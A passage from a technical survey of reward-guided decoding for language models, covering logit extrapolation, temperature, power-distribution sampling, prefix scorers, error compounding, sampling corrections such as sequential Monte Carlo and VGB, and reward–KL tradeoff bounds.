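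Zhu and colleagues then repeated the procedure at w = 2, using the model from the first round as the tuned model. This reduced solution length by 54.63%, with accuracy close to or above the base model's. In theory, two rounds at w = 2 are the same as one round at w = 4, both for each token and for whole responses, because squaring a ratio twice raises it to the fourth power. The reduction should therefore have been between 42% and 48%, but it was larger than at w = 10. The trained models evidently don't reproduce the mixtures exactly, so their nominal w is only a rough guide to their KL coefficient.

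They also tested DeRa itself at w = 2 on four chat models. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, it raised the tuned model's win rate from 26.2% to 36.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 45.5% to 58.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. A 3-billion-parameter Llama also improved, from 11.6% to 19.8%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 15.6% to 9.9%. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, DeRa's scores for the two smaller models are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

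In a third experiment, they trained an extra layer that made a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer briefly, and mixed the logits with and without it. Negative values of w reverse the sign of the reward, so here they penalized brevity. This made the model reason for longer and raised its average accuracy by nearly 4% above the original model's.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, train a student on its own responses with the weighted log-ratio as the objective, and state that the weight is 1/β. In one experiment, the base and student were the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the teacher was a version of it tuned by reinforcement learning. The student averaged 48.0% on four mathematics benchmarks with w = 1.25 and 46.5% with w = 1, compared with 46.0% for the teacher. At w = 1.5, training could become unstable and performance could fall, which they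 attribute to tokens with excessively large log-ratios. *REOPD* (2026) criticizes using one weight above 1 for all tokens for the same reason.

The optimum of this objective is the whole-response distribution for weight w. For efficiency, however, the training updates ignore each token's effect on later terms of the objective. At a given prefix, such an update moves the student toward the token-level mixture, so the student has the same error as DeRa.

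*RISE* (2026) compares extrapolating logits with extrapolating parameters. Extrapolating parameters produces a single model whose predictions at different positions are consistent with one another, but it requires building that model first. That model isn't necessarily the optimum for β/w, because the formula applies to probabilities, not parameters.

In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) mix a tuned and an untuned image diffusion model at each denoising step. For w between 0 and 1, the images scored almost the same as those of retrained models, with an average error of 0.00036 on a learned preference score whose standard deviation was 0.0014. Above 1, quality eventually deteriorated. They suggest that extrapolation can make the mixture's variance invalid, but this can't happen when both models use the same variance at each step, as in their main derivation, because the mixture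 then has that variance too. The leftover factor still applies. For normal distributions with equal variance, its log is exactly w(w − 1) times the KL divergence, so the error grows quickly beyond w = 1.

### Sampling temperature

Dividing the combined logits by a temperature T changes the next-token rule to

π_ref(v | h)^(1/T) × exp( (λ/T) × s(h, v) ) / normalizer

A temperature of 0.5 doubles the guidance weight, but it also squares the base model's probabilities. The two changes can work against each other, as they do for the three tokens that could follow "The service was".

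| Setting | slow | fine | superb | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, T = 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| λ = 1, T = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| λ = 2, T = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Lowering the temperature reduces the expected score, because the base model's higher probability for "slow" outweighs the reward. Doubling λ at T = 1 raises the expected score.

For whole responses, the same change raises the tilted distribution to the power 1/T. If λ = 1/β, the result is exactly the optimum for a KL coefficient of βT and a different reward, r + β(1 − T) × log π_ref. Below T = 1, the penalty per nat of divergence is smaller, but the new reward also favors responses that are more probable under the base model. λ can therefore be read as 1/β for the original reward only when sampling at T = 1.

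Sampling from DeRa at temperature T changes the exponents on the tuned and base probabilities to w/T and (1 − w)/T, which add up to 1/T instead of 1. For their chat examples, Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded unlikely tokens. At w = 10, the exponents were about 14.3 and −12.9. The incoherent text they got there was therefore not sampled from the mixture for β/10, even at the level of single tokens.

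### Sharpening whole responses

The power distribution is the counterpart of temperature for whole responses. It raises each response's probability to a power α above 1 and renormalizes once over all responses. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* shows that this is the tilted distribution when the reward is the base model's own log-probability, with α = 1 + 1/β. The guidance weight on this reward, 1/β, is then α − 1.

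Sampling each token at temperature 1/α doesn't produce the power distribution. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that this method divides the α-th power of each response's probability by a product of per-token normalizers. DeRa has the same problem, since lowering the temperature is equivalent to extrapolating away from a model that gives every token the same probability.

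*Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi et al., 2026) gives an example with two-token answers. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the second token is *a* with probability 0.9, and after *b*, both tokens are equally likely. At α = 2, temperature sampling begins with *b* 30.8% of the time, because its first choice depends only on 0.6² and 0.4². The power distribution begins with *b* 21.3% of the time, because no answer beginning with *b* has a probability above 0.20, while *aa* has 0.54. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) constructs a case in which the two methods prefer different first tokens.

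The gap between temperature sampling and the power distribution depends on how uncertain the rest of the response is. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* measures this uncertainty with the Rényi entropy over all possible continuations, H_α = log(Σ p^α)/(1 − α). Compared with temperature sampling, the power distribution multiplies the odds of one token against another by exp((1 − α) × ΔH_α), where ΔH_α is the entropy of the first token's continuations minus that of the second's. If the first token's continuations have an entropy 2 nats higher, its relative odds fall by a factor of about 400 at α = 4.

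Several samplers from 2026 are designed to sample from the power distribution without training. For example, *Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo to correct for the per-token normalizers. But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such samplers don't reach their target distribution at realistic compute budgets. With 64 parallel responses at α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final responses all descended from only 6 distinct beginnings. Changing α from 1.5 to 4 hardly affected how probable the samples were. A simple search that periodically kept the most probable partial responses achieved most of the accuracy gains.

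To test the power distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues trained a model to approximate it more closely than the samplers do. The gains over low-temperature sampling were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks. This is less surprising because the reward is the model's log-probability, which helps only when probable answers tend to be correct.

Potraghloo and colleagues report better results from training. Their trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 78.5% of a set of MATH500 problems at temperature 1/4, compared with 70.1% for the untrained model at the same temperature and 50.3% at temperature 1. Their target was α = 4, but when they trained a smaller model and estimated the exponent it had learned, the highest value was 2.02. The accuracy gain is well above their standard error of about 2.9 points, but it is evidence of partial sharpening, not of the power distribution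 at α = 4.

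## Imperfect scorers, long responses and ways to correct the output

The average future reward is a biased scorer, but it still measures something about unfinished text. ARGS (Khanov et al.) uses a cruder scorer, an ordinary reward model trained only on finished responses.

ARGS works to some extent. It achieved 19.56% more reward than greedy decoding with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a reward model that identified the preferred response in 74.58% of validation pairs. GPT-4 rated the ARGS response at least as good in 64.33% of comparisons. The reward model has to score every candidate, but 10 candidates per step worked almost as well as 40.

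### Training on finished and partial responses

The usual training loss for a reward model compares only the scores of finished responses. Rashid and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that a reward model can therefore minimize this loss and still assign any values to partial responses. For example, it could give every unfinished response a score of 0, and the base model would then choose every token but the last during guided decoding.

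The theorem covers only what the loss determines. In practice, a trained network that rates whole responses well probably gives related scores to their beginnings, which would explain why ARGS raises the reward. But nothing makes those scores equal the soft value, so there is no reason to read the ARGS weight as 1/β.

Rashid and colleagues' own method, PARGS, also trains the reward model on partial text. They cut both responses in a comparison to the same length and assume that the preferred response also has the better beginning. They show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, σ(s(h₁) − s(h₂)) equals the probability that a response beginning with h₁ is preferred to one beginning with h₂.

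This doesn't always hold, because one score per prefix may be unable to match all the probabilities. Suppose a dull opening always leads to a reward of 0, a good one always leads to 5, and a risky one leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability. The risky opening beats the dull one 75% of the time, which requires a score gap of 1.1. It beats the good one half the time, which requires a gap of 0. Together these put the good opening 1.1 above the dull one, but it beats the dull one 99.3% of the time, which requires a gap of 5.

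Theorem 3 in the same paper describes what PARGS samples. Let P_t be the base model's distribution over prefixes of t tokens, reweighted by exp(λ × score) and renormalized. Then

π_λ(v | h) ∝ P_t(hv) / P_t−1(h)

where h has t − 1 tokens. P_t and P_t−1 are the optimal policies for two different problems, one for each prefix length. If they came from a single policy over whole responses, adding up P_t(hv) over all tokens v would give P_t−1(h), but in general it doesn't. Rashid and colleagues accept this as a tradeoff, since the next-token probabilities of a single whole-response policy are intractable.

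The formula holds for any prefix scorer, including the one in ARGS, because s(h) is the same for every candidate and cancels. Training the scorer on partial text makes its scores more meaningful, but it doesn't make the decoder sample from the tilted distribution.

Rashid and colleagues measured the average rewards in the table on 100 samples, using a separate reward model trained on full responses. The standard errors are 0.2 to 0.3 for the summaries and mostly about 0.1 for UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions.

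| Method | Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling without guidance | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 responses | 2.20 | 1.15 |

GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS in 73% of the summary comparisons and to Controlled Decoding in 75%. The margins were smaller on UltraFeedback, where PARGS won 42% of its comparisons with ARGS and tied 23%. For Llama-2-7B, scoring 10 candidates per token adds 0.47 times the base model's computation, while drawing 10 responses adds 9 times the base model's computation.

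ARGS again did better than Controlled Decoding. These tests measure reward and preference, so they show that PARGS is a better scorer in practice, but not that it brings the decoder closer to the tilted distribution.

### How the guidance weight magnifies errors

If a scorer overrates one candidate token relative to another by δ units of reward, the guided decoder multiplies the odds of the overrated token against the other by an extra exp(λδ). An error of 0.02 units raises the odds by 2% at λ = 1 and by 22% at λ = 10. At λ = 100, which is within the range Deng and Raffel used, the same error multiplies them by 7.4.

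Rohatgi and colleagues use a simple example to show how such errors build up over a response. Each token is *a*, *b* or *c*, the base model picks each with equal probability, and a response is valid if it contains no *c*. The target is the base model's distribution over valid responses, in which *a* and *b* are equally likely at every step. The scorer's only error is to overrate every prefix ending in *a*, which raises the multiplier for that token by a factor of 1 + ε. The decoder therefore picks *a* slightly too often at every step. The total variation distance between its output distribution and the target grows in proportion to ε√T, where T is the number of tokens, until it approaches the maximum of 1.

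The table gives the approximate distance if the scorer overrates *a* by 0.02 units, so that 1 + ε = exp(0.02λ).

| λ | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

At λ = 10, the decoder picks *a* 55% of the time. A 200-token response then has about 110 *a*'s on average, while the target has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 7. For small errors, the distance depends on λδ√T, so doubling the guidance weight increases the distance as much as making the response four times as long.

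Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove an upper limit on the error an imperfect scorer can cause. The limit depends on M_t, the base model's average of exp(λ × change in score) at token t. If the scorer is the soft value, M_t equals 1 at every step. If every M_t is within a factor of 1 + ε of 1, the decoder's total variation distance from the tilted distribution is at most 2Tε, where T is the number of tokens. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so for 200 tokens the limit is informative only if ε is below 0.25%.

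### Late scores and consistent scores

A scorer can also be wrong because its scores lag behind the tokens. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, each token is 0 or 1, the base model picks each with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. The guidance weight equals the number of tokens, so the tilted distribution picks 1 with probability 0.73 at each step. But the scorer gives each prefix the soft value of that prefix without its last token. Both candidates for the next token therefore get the same score, and the decoder samples from the base model as if the guidance weight were 0.

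With 200 tokens, these scores are off by at most about 0.003 units of reward. But the expected reward is 0.50 instead of 0.73, and the decoder's penalized reward is 0.12 below the maximum, whatever the length. Each token barely affects the average, so a tiny error in the score can hide the token's effect.

Errors don't build up in this way when a scorer is consistent, meaning it is the exact soft value for some other reward. The log-ratio of a tuned model to the base model is consistent at a weight of 1, because the tuned model's next-token probabilities add up to one. A network trained to predict rewards isn't guaranteed to be consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why scorers learned implicitly seem to guide decoding better than those learned by regression.

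They also show that a scorer can be accurate by some common measures, such as mean squared error in its soft values or average accuracy over the base model's text, and still not contain enough information for any efficient algorithm to guarantee useful samples. The prefixes that matter most are the ones the tilted distribution favors, which the base model may rarely write.

### One weight and many divergences

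By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A fixed λ does not determine the total or per-token divergence, because both depend on how the reward changes with length.

Response length affects divergence even when the scorer is exact, as the earlier example of responses made of 0s and 1s shows. If the reward is the number of 1s and λ = 1, each token adds 0.11 nats, so a 10-token response has a divergence of 1.1 nats and a 200-token response has 22. If the reward is the share of 1s and λ = 10, the 10-token response still has a divergence of 1.1 nats, but the 200-token response has only 0.06 because each token has little effect on the reward. Depending on the reward, the same λ can therefore give long responses much more or much less divergence than short ones, so an operator who wants similar divergence for both would have to vary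 λ with length.

In either case, scoring errors add to the total divergence as the response gets longer, without increasing the reward. If the errors vary between candidates with a standard deviation of δ, they add about λ²δ²/2 nats per token. With δ = 0.02, this is 0.04 nats over 200 tokens at λ = 1, but 4 nats at λ = 10.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to get the right distribution is to drop the prefix scorer and go back to rejection sampling. This accepts a complete response from the base model with probability exp(λ × (r − r_max)), where r is the response's reward and r_max is the highest possible reward.

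On average, this takes exp(λ × r_max)/Z(x) responses. In the example with curt, polite and warm replies, raising λ from 1 to 4 increases the number from about 4 to 18. For responses of 200 tokens, each 0 or 1, with a tilted distribution that picks 1 with probability 0.73, the number is about 10³³, although no token's probability rises by more than a factor of 1.46.

Rejection sampling can also work one token at a time, by proposing tokens from the base model and accepting them according to the prefix scorer. In the same example, this takes fewer than two proposals per token. But it samples from the guided decoder's distribution, so it makes the same errors whenever the scorer is wrong.

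It can also be slow when the sampler has only a general bound on the scores. For rewards between −1 and 1, Madhow and colleagues give a limit of e^(2λ) proposals per step, which is 7.4 at λ = 1 and 2,981 at λ = 4. Their sampler learns a separate acceptance threshold for each intermediate state and allows a small error. In a fixed-prompt test on a diffusion language model, it matched best-of-N with 20–40% fewer queries.

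### Weighting complete responses

Importance weights undo the division by M_1 × … × M_T that separates a guided decoder from the tilted distribution, provided that the scorer gives finished responses their true reward:

1. Generate N responses with the guided decoder.
2. Weight each response by its product of the M_t, which the decoder can calculate from its normalizers and scores.
3. Pick one response with probability proportional to its weight.

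With the crude scorer that gives 0 to all unfinished text, the decoder begins 70% of replies to the complaint with "Noted" and 30% with "Sorry". The products are 1 for "Noted" and 3.50 for "Sorry". Multiplying each share by its product gives 0.70 and 1.05, which is the correct ratio of 40 to 60. The correction becomes exact only as N grows, and it changes nothing when N = 1.

The weights are especially informative when a decoder enforces a strict rule by removing forbidden tokens. M_t is then the base model's total probability for the permitted tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A decoder that checks one token at a time can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", which it can no longer finish sensibly.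 The base model puts almost all its probability on the forbidden ending "age", so M_t is close to zero and the response gets almost no weight.

Calculating M_t exactly would mean checking every token in a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000 tokens. Lipkin and colleagues instead draw tokens from the base model until one passes, never drawing a rejected token twice, and then continue until a second one passes. The number of rejections and their total probability give an unbiased estimate of M_t, which is enough to keep the correction valid.

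The main drawback of importance weighting is the number of responses it needs. Chan and colleagues cite a result that this number grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the decoder's distribution. A divergence of 5 nats needs on the order of 150 responses, and 10 nats about 22,000. Since scoring errors at each token add to this divergence, the method suits short responses or accurate scorers.

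Zhu and Lu use the same weights in the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which keeps one current response and repeatedly generates a new one with the guided decoder. The new response replaces the current one if its product is larger. Otherwise, it does so with probability equal to its product divided by the current response's product. When the M_t are within about 1/T of 1, each round removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so each tenfold reduction in error takes the same number of extra rounds.

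### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance weights reveal a bad beginning only after the decoder has finished the response. *Power-SMC* notes that applying them all at once to long responses makes them extremely variable. Sequential Monte Carlo applies them during generation:

1. Start with N copies of the prompt.
2. Extend each copy by one token with the guided decoder, and multiply its weight by M_t.
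3. When the weights become too uneven, draw N new copies in proportion to them, so that promising beginnings multiply and poor ones disappear. Then reset the weights.
4. Repeat until every copy is finished, and pick one in proportion to its weight.

The copies can instead come from the base model, weighted at each step by exp(λ × change in score). Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a given scorer, proposing tokens with the guided decoder minimizes the variance of the one-step weights. *Sampling for Quality* shows that the weights also depend on the target. When tokens are sampled at a lower temperature, the weight includes the normalizer if the target sharpens whole responses, but not if it sharpens each next-token distribution separately.

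Sequential Monte Carlo needs about N times the computation of a single guided response, and the N that theory requires can be enormous. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, study the version that proposes tokens from the base model. They bound its total variation distance from the target by

T × √( C × (D + 1) / N )

where C is the largest factor by which the target raises any token's probability, and D measures the scorer's error. (D bounds the chi-squared divergence between the correct distribution over prefixes and the one that the scorer implies.) With T = 200, C = 2 and D = 1, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes 16 million copies. This is a worst-case figure, and their own experiments used 32 copies.

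The paper also shows that the number of copies has to grow with the length of the response. Even with an exact scorer, this version needs at least about √T copies, although a single guided response would already be correct. Redrawing the copies makes them depend on one another, a problem that Golowich and colleagues avoid by accepting or rejecting each new token separately. But if the scorer is wrong by up to a constant factor, no method that chooses which copies to keep without looking ahead can succeed with a fixed number of copies.

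Zhu and Lu prove a lower bound on the worst-case computation needed by any algorithm that samples tokens from the base model and queries the scorer. If the M_t can differ from 1 by a factor of 1 + ε, this computation grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For T = 200 tokens, that expression is about 4 when ε is 1% and about 330,000 when ε is 10%. One-step errors of 10% can compound until the early scores carry almost no information about the final reward.

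### Deleting tokens at random

Rohatgi and colleagues' own algorithm, VGB, lets the decoder go back. It treats generation as a random walk over unfinished and finished responses. From a prefix h, each step works as follows:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at h.
2. Otherwise, give deletion of the last token the weight exp(λ × s(h)), and give each candidate v the weight π_ref(v | h) × exp(λ × s(hv)).
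3. Choose among these moves in proportion to their weights.

At the prompt there is nothing to delete, and at a finished response deletion is the only possible move.

The weights for adding a token sum to exp(λ × s(h)) times M, where M is the next step's M_t. When the walk moves, it therefore deletes a token with probability 1/(1 + M). If the possible continuations score much worse than the prefix, M is small and deletion is likely. With the late scorer described above, the scores don't distinguish adding a 0 from adding a 1. But the walk then deletes a 0 with probability 0.65 and a 1 with probability 0.41, so it corrects its choices afterward.

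The long-run distribution is correct because the walk crosses each link between a prefix h and its extension hv equally often in both directions. The crossing rate for each link is proportional to π_ref(hv) × exp(λ × s(hv)), where π_ref(hv) is the base model's probability of writing hv. The time spent at a point is proportional to the sum of the rates of its links. A finished response has only one link, with a rate proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(λ × r(y)) if it is scored with the true reward. Finished responses therefore follow the tilted distribution even if the scores of unfinished ones are wrong.

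Inaccurate scores slow the walk down. If the multipliers exp(λ × s) are within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct ones, the number of steps grows as T² × (1 + ε)⁴. The walk may stop at an unfinished response, and repeating it until it stops at a finished one brings the total to about T³ steps. A modified walk needs about T². For 200 tokens, that is still 40,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with 200 for ordinary guided decoding. Even with an exact scorer, for which M equals 1, half of all moves are deletions.

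This is consistent with Zhu and Lu's exponential limit because VGB's guarantee requires every score to be within a fixed factor of the truth, whereas their limit covers cases where small one-step errors can compound. In their comparison, computation grows as T³ for VGB and the Metropolis–Hastings method and as T² for sequential Monte Carlo, but halving the permitted error doubles the computation for sequential Monte Carlo and adds only a fixed amount for the other two.

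*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the walk to models that can fill in tokens in any order. Its finished outputs also follow the exact target in the long run.

### Experiments on correcting the output

Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with token-level guidance using trained scorers. On the task with tokens *a*, *b* and *c*, VGB's output had a lower KL divergence from the target, and its advantage grew with length. This result is the most direct evidence for the method, because the divergence can be measured on a task this small.

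They also trained a small transformer on balanced strings of brackets and had it complete a prefix made only of round brackets, which were less common in training. They compared VGB with blockwise selection and blockwise rejection sampling, using a similar number of base model queries for each. No setting of the other two methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

A third test used Qwen-2.5-0.5B to write test cases for a Python function. All the compared outputs were valid, so only their distribution mattered. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for token-level guidance, a difference of about two standard errors. Token-level guidance was slightly better on the distribution of data types, but the difference was within the margin of error. VGB generally needed more computation. The implementation stopped at the first finished response, which saves time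 but can bias the result.

Golowich and colleagues tested sequential Monte Carlo on a task where they knew the target. The base model was Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt, and the target was the same model with a different prompt, such as one that asks for the same story written as a news article. They could therefore calculate exact scores and add controlled errors to them. The sampling error rose with the scorer's error and with the divergence per token between the target and the base model. With 2 to 128 copies, sequential Monte Carlo was consistently more accurate than importance weights or best-of-N.

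Better proposals reduce the number of copies that sequential Monte Carlo needs. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied strict formats such as JSON. With ordinary token filtering, the decoder can keep opening braces until the response runs out of room, because each brace is allowed when it is added. Their method removes tokens that can't lead to a valid response within the remaining length. A stronger version also uses a simple statistical model of the base model to estimate how likely a valid ending is. With these proposals, sequential Monte Carlo approached the target distribution with significantly fewer copies than with ordinary filtering.

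A more accurate distribution doesn't always produce better answers. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) combines next-token probabilities from several reasoning traces to write one answer, and tests a correction that uses weights and resampling. The correction mostly changed the wording of answers rather than task performance, so the paper keeps the decoder that takes less compute. In Chan and colleagues' example with physicists and authors, by contrast, normalizing at each token changed the ranking of completions almost completely. The benefit seems to depend on whether early tokens commit the decoder to different outcomes.

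Golowich and colleagues found a stronger conflict between accuracy and closeness to the target distribution on mathematics problems. With 32 copies, sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of Math500 problems. On 10 of these problems, they then varied how sharply the scorer separated good partial solutions from bad ones, which is similar to raising λ. Settings that moved the scorer's distribution further from the target often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also lose some correct ones. That loss does little harm when one correct solution is enough.

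## How much reward each unit of KL buys as the weight grows

Suppose a decoder samples exactly from the tilted distribution, and the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. We then only need to work out the expected reward and the KL divergence from the base model for each guidance weight λ. Both can be derived from a single function of λ.

### One function for reward and divergence

For a fixed prompt, let

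A(λ) = log E_ref[exp(λr)]

where the average is over whole responses from the base model. This is the log of the normalizer Z(x). Its derivative is

A′(λ) = E_ref[r × exp(λr)] / E_ref[exp(λr)]

which is the expected reward under the tilted distribution, because the tilted distribution weights each response by exp(λr). Differentiating again gives the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution. A variance is never negative, so the expected reward never falls as λ grows.

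The log-ratio of tilted to base probability is λr − A(λ) for every response. Averaging it over the tilted distribution gives the divergence:

KL = λA′(λ) − A(λ)

The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to λ is λA″(λ), and the derivative of the expected reward is A″(λ). Dividing the reward derivative by the KL derivative gives the slope of the reward–KL frontier, which is 1/λ, or β. At any point on the frontier, a small increase in divergence raises expected reward by β units per nat.

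The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, in which curt, polite and warm replies have base probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| λ | Expected reward | Variance of the reward | KL (nats) | Reward per extra nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.5 |
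| 4 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 2.54 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.998 | 0.002 | 2.98 | 0.125 |

The last column shows how much expected reward the decoder gains per additional nat of KL divergence, a rate that falls as λ grows. The first quarter of a nat raises the expected reward by 0.46, while going from λ = 4 to λ = 8 uses 0.45 nats and adds only 0.09. At λ = 4, the decoder has gained 1.56 units of reward for 2.54 nats, an average of 0.61 per nat, but any further divergence adds at most 0.25 per nat.

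A developer who would accept another nat of divergence only in return for at least a quarter of a unit of reward should therefore set λ to 4. Using the same λ on every prompt makes the reward gained per extra nat equal across prompts, which maximizes the average reward for a given average KL. If that rate were 1 on one prompt and 0.25 on another, shifting a little divergence from the second prompt to the first would raise the total reward without changing the average KL.

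### Small weights and the square-root law

When λ is small, only the mean μ and variance σ² of the base model's rewards matter, because A(λ) ≈ λμ + λ²σ²/2. The formulas above then give

reward gain ≈ λσ²

KL ≈ λ²σ²/2

and eliminating λ leaves

reward gain ≈ σ × √(2 × KL)

Doubling a small weight doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence. At λ = 0.1 in the example, the approximations give a gain of 0.033 and a divergence of 0.0016 nats, and the exact values are 0.034 and 0.0017.

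If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution, the square-root law is exact at every weight. Tilting then shifts the mean reward by λσ² and leaves the spread unchanged. Raising the expected reward by one standard deviation requires 0.5 nats of KL, two require 2 nats, and three require 4.5 nats.

Other distributions depart from the law because their variance changes as λ grows. The gain at weight λ is λ times the average variance over all weights from 0 to λ. In the example, the variance first rises as the rare warm replies become more common, so at λ = 2 the law predicts a gain of 0.85, while the true gain is 1.03. The error is much larger when success is rare. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the base model is right 1% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 50% takes λ = 4.6 and 1.61 nats of KL. The law predicts a gain of 0.18 for that much KL, but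 the true gain is 0.49.

### A ceiling for every method

Experiments had found that reward gains from tuning and from best-of-N grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, explains this as an upper bound. The bound needs one assumption, that the base model's rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that for some number s and every λ,

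A(λ) − λμ ≤ λ²s²/2

Roughly, the rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s.

The proof follows from the optimality of the tilted distribution. No policy π can have a higher penalized reward than the maximum, A(λ)/λ, so

E_π[r] − μ ≤ KL/λ + (A(λ) − λμ)/λ ≤ KL/λ + λs²/2

This holds for every positive λ, whether or not anyone used λ to build π. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 × KL)/s, which gives

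reward gain ≤ s × √(2 × KL)

The number s is at least as large as the standard deviation σ, so using σ in its place can make the ceiling too low. In the example, σ is 0.57, but the smallest s that satisfies the assumption is about 0.70. At a KL of 0.25 nats, using σ would give a ceiling of 0.41, but the tilted distribution gains 0.46. The correct ceiling is 0.50. The correct ceiling meets the true frontier near λ = 2.6.

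Bounded rewards always satisfy the assumption. If they lie between 0 and R, we can set s = R/2, which gives the ceiling that Aminian and colleagues use, R × √(KL/2). This ceiling is valid but loose, at 0.71 for a quarter of a nat in the example.

Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed this limit, because the limit depends only on how rewards vary under the base model. If all the answers the base model is likely to write get about the same reward, no decoding method can raise the reward much without a large divergence. Mroueh also proves a second limit, which uses the divergence in the opposite direction and the spread of rewards under the steered model instead of the base model. Both limits hold, so the lower one applies.

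### Where the divergence levels off

As λ grows, probability concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, and the divergence approaches log(1/p), where p is the base model's total probability for those responses. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves the same formula for any sampler that keeps only responses above a reward threshold, where p is the probability of passing the threshold.

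The warm reply has p = 0.05, so the limit in the example is log 20, or 3.00 nats. By λ = 8 the decoder is within 0.02 nats of it, and raising the weight further does almost nothing. For the problem that the base model solves one time in a hundred, the limit is 4.61 nats. The first 1.61 nats raise accuracy to 50%, and going from 50% to 100% takes another 3 nats.

With a learned reward for open-ended text, decoding usually doesn't reach the limit. For example, if the best response is a particular 200-token answer whose tokens each have a base probability of about 0.37, its log(1/p) is about 200 nats, far more KL than anyone would allow. In that case, the frontier keeps rising throughout the range of weights a developer would consider.

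### Heavy-tailed rewards

Mroueh notes that most reward models have no built-in bound, because their last layer can output any number. If very high rewards are common enough, A(λ) can be infinite.

Suppose the base model's rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Then E_ref[exp(λr)] is 1/(1 − λ) for λ < 1 and infinite for λ ≥ 1. For λ < 1, the tilted distribution is also exponential, with a mean of 1/(1 − λ). The expected reward is 2 at λ = 0.5, where the KL is 0.31 nats, and 10 at λ = 0.9, where the KL is 6.7 nats. Each additional nat raises the expected reward by at least one unit, however far the policy moves from the base model. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum if the KL coefficient is 1 or less, because a policy can always improve it by favoring rarer and higher rewards.

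For tails of this kind, Mroueh proves a weaker ceiling, s × √(2 × KL) + c × KL. It requires

A(λ) − λμ ≤ λ²s²/(2(1 − cλ))

for weights below 1/c. Here s and c are both 1. The second term eventually dominates, so the ceiling rises in proportion to the divergence instead of its square root.

With still heavier tails, KL divergence doesn't limit the expected reward. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ for any t above 1. Then A(λ) is infinite at every positive weight. A policy could copy the base model 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise sample from the base model conditioned on a reward above a million. Such responses have a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so the divergence is at most 0.0001 × log(10¹⁸), or 0.004 nats, while the expected reward rises by about 150.

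A real language model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses, so A(λ) is always finite. But the frontier can still depend on a few responses so rare that no sample of practical size would contain one.

### An exact formula for the gain

The square-root bound limits every policy but doesn't give the gain of the best one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an exact formula for the tilted distribution:

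reward gain = β × ( KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*) )

The sum in parentheses is the Jeffreys divergence. The proof averages the log-ratio of tilted to base probability, λr − A(λ), in two ways:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = λ × E_π*[r] − A(λ)

−KL(π_ref ‖ π*) = λ × E_ref[r] − A(λ)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes A(λ), and dividing by λ gives the formula. At λ = 1 in the example, the two divergences are 0.252 and 0.209 nats, which add up to the gain of 0.461.

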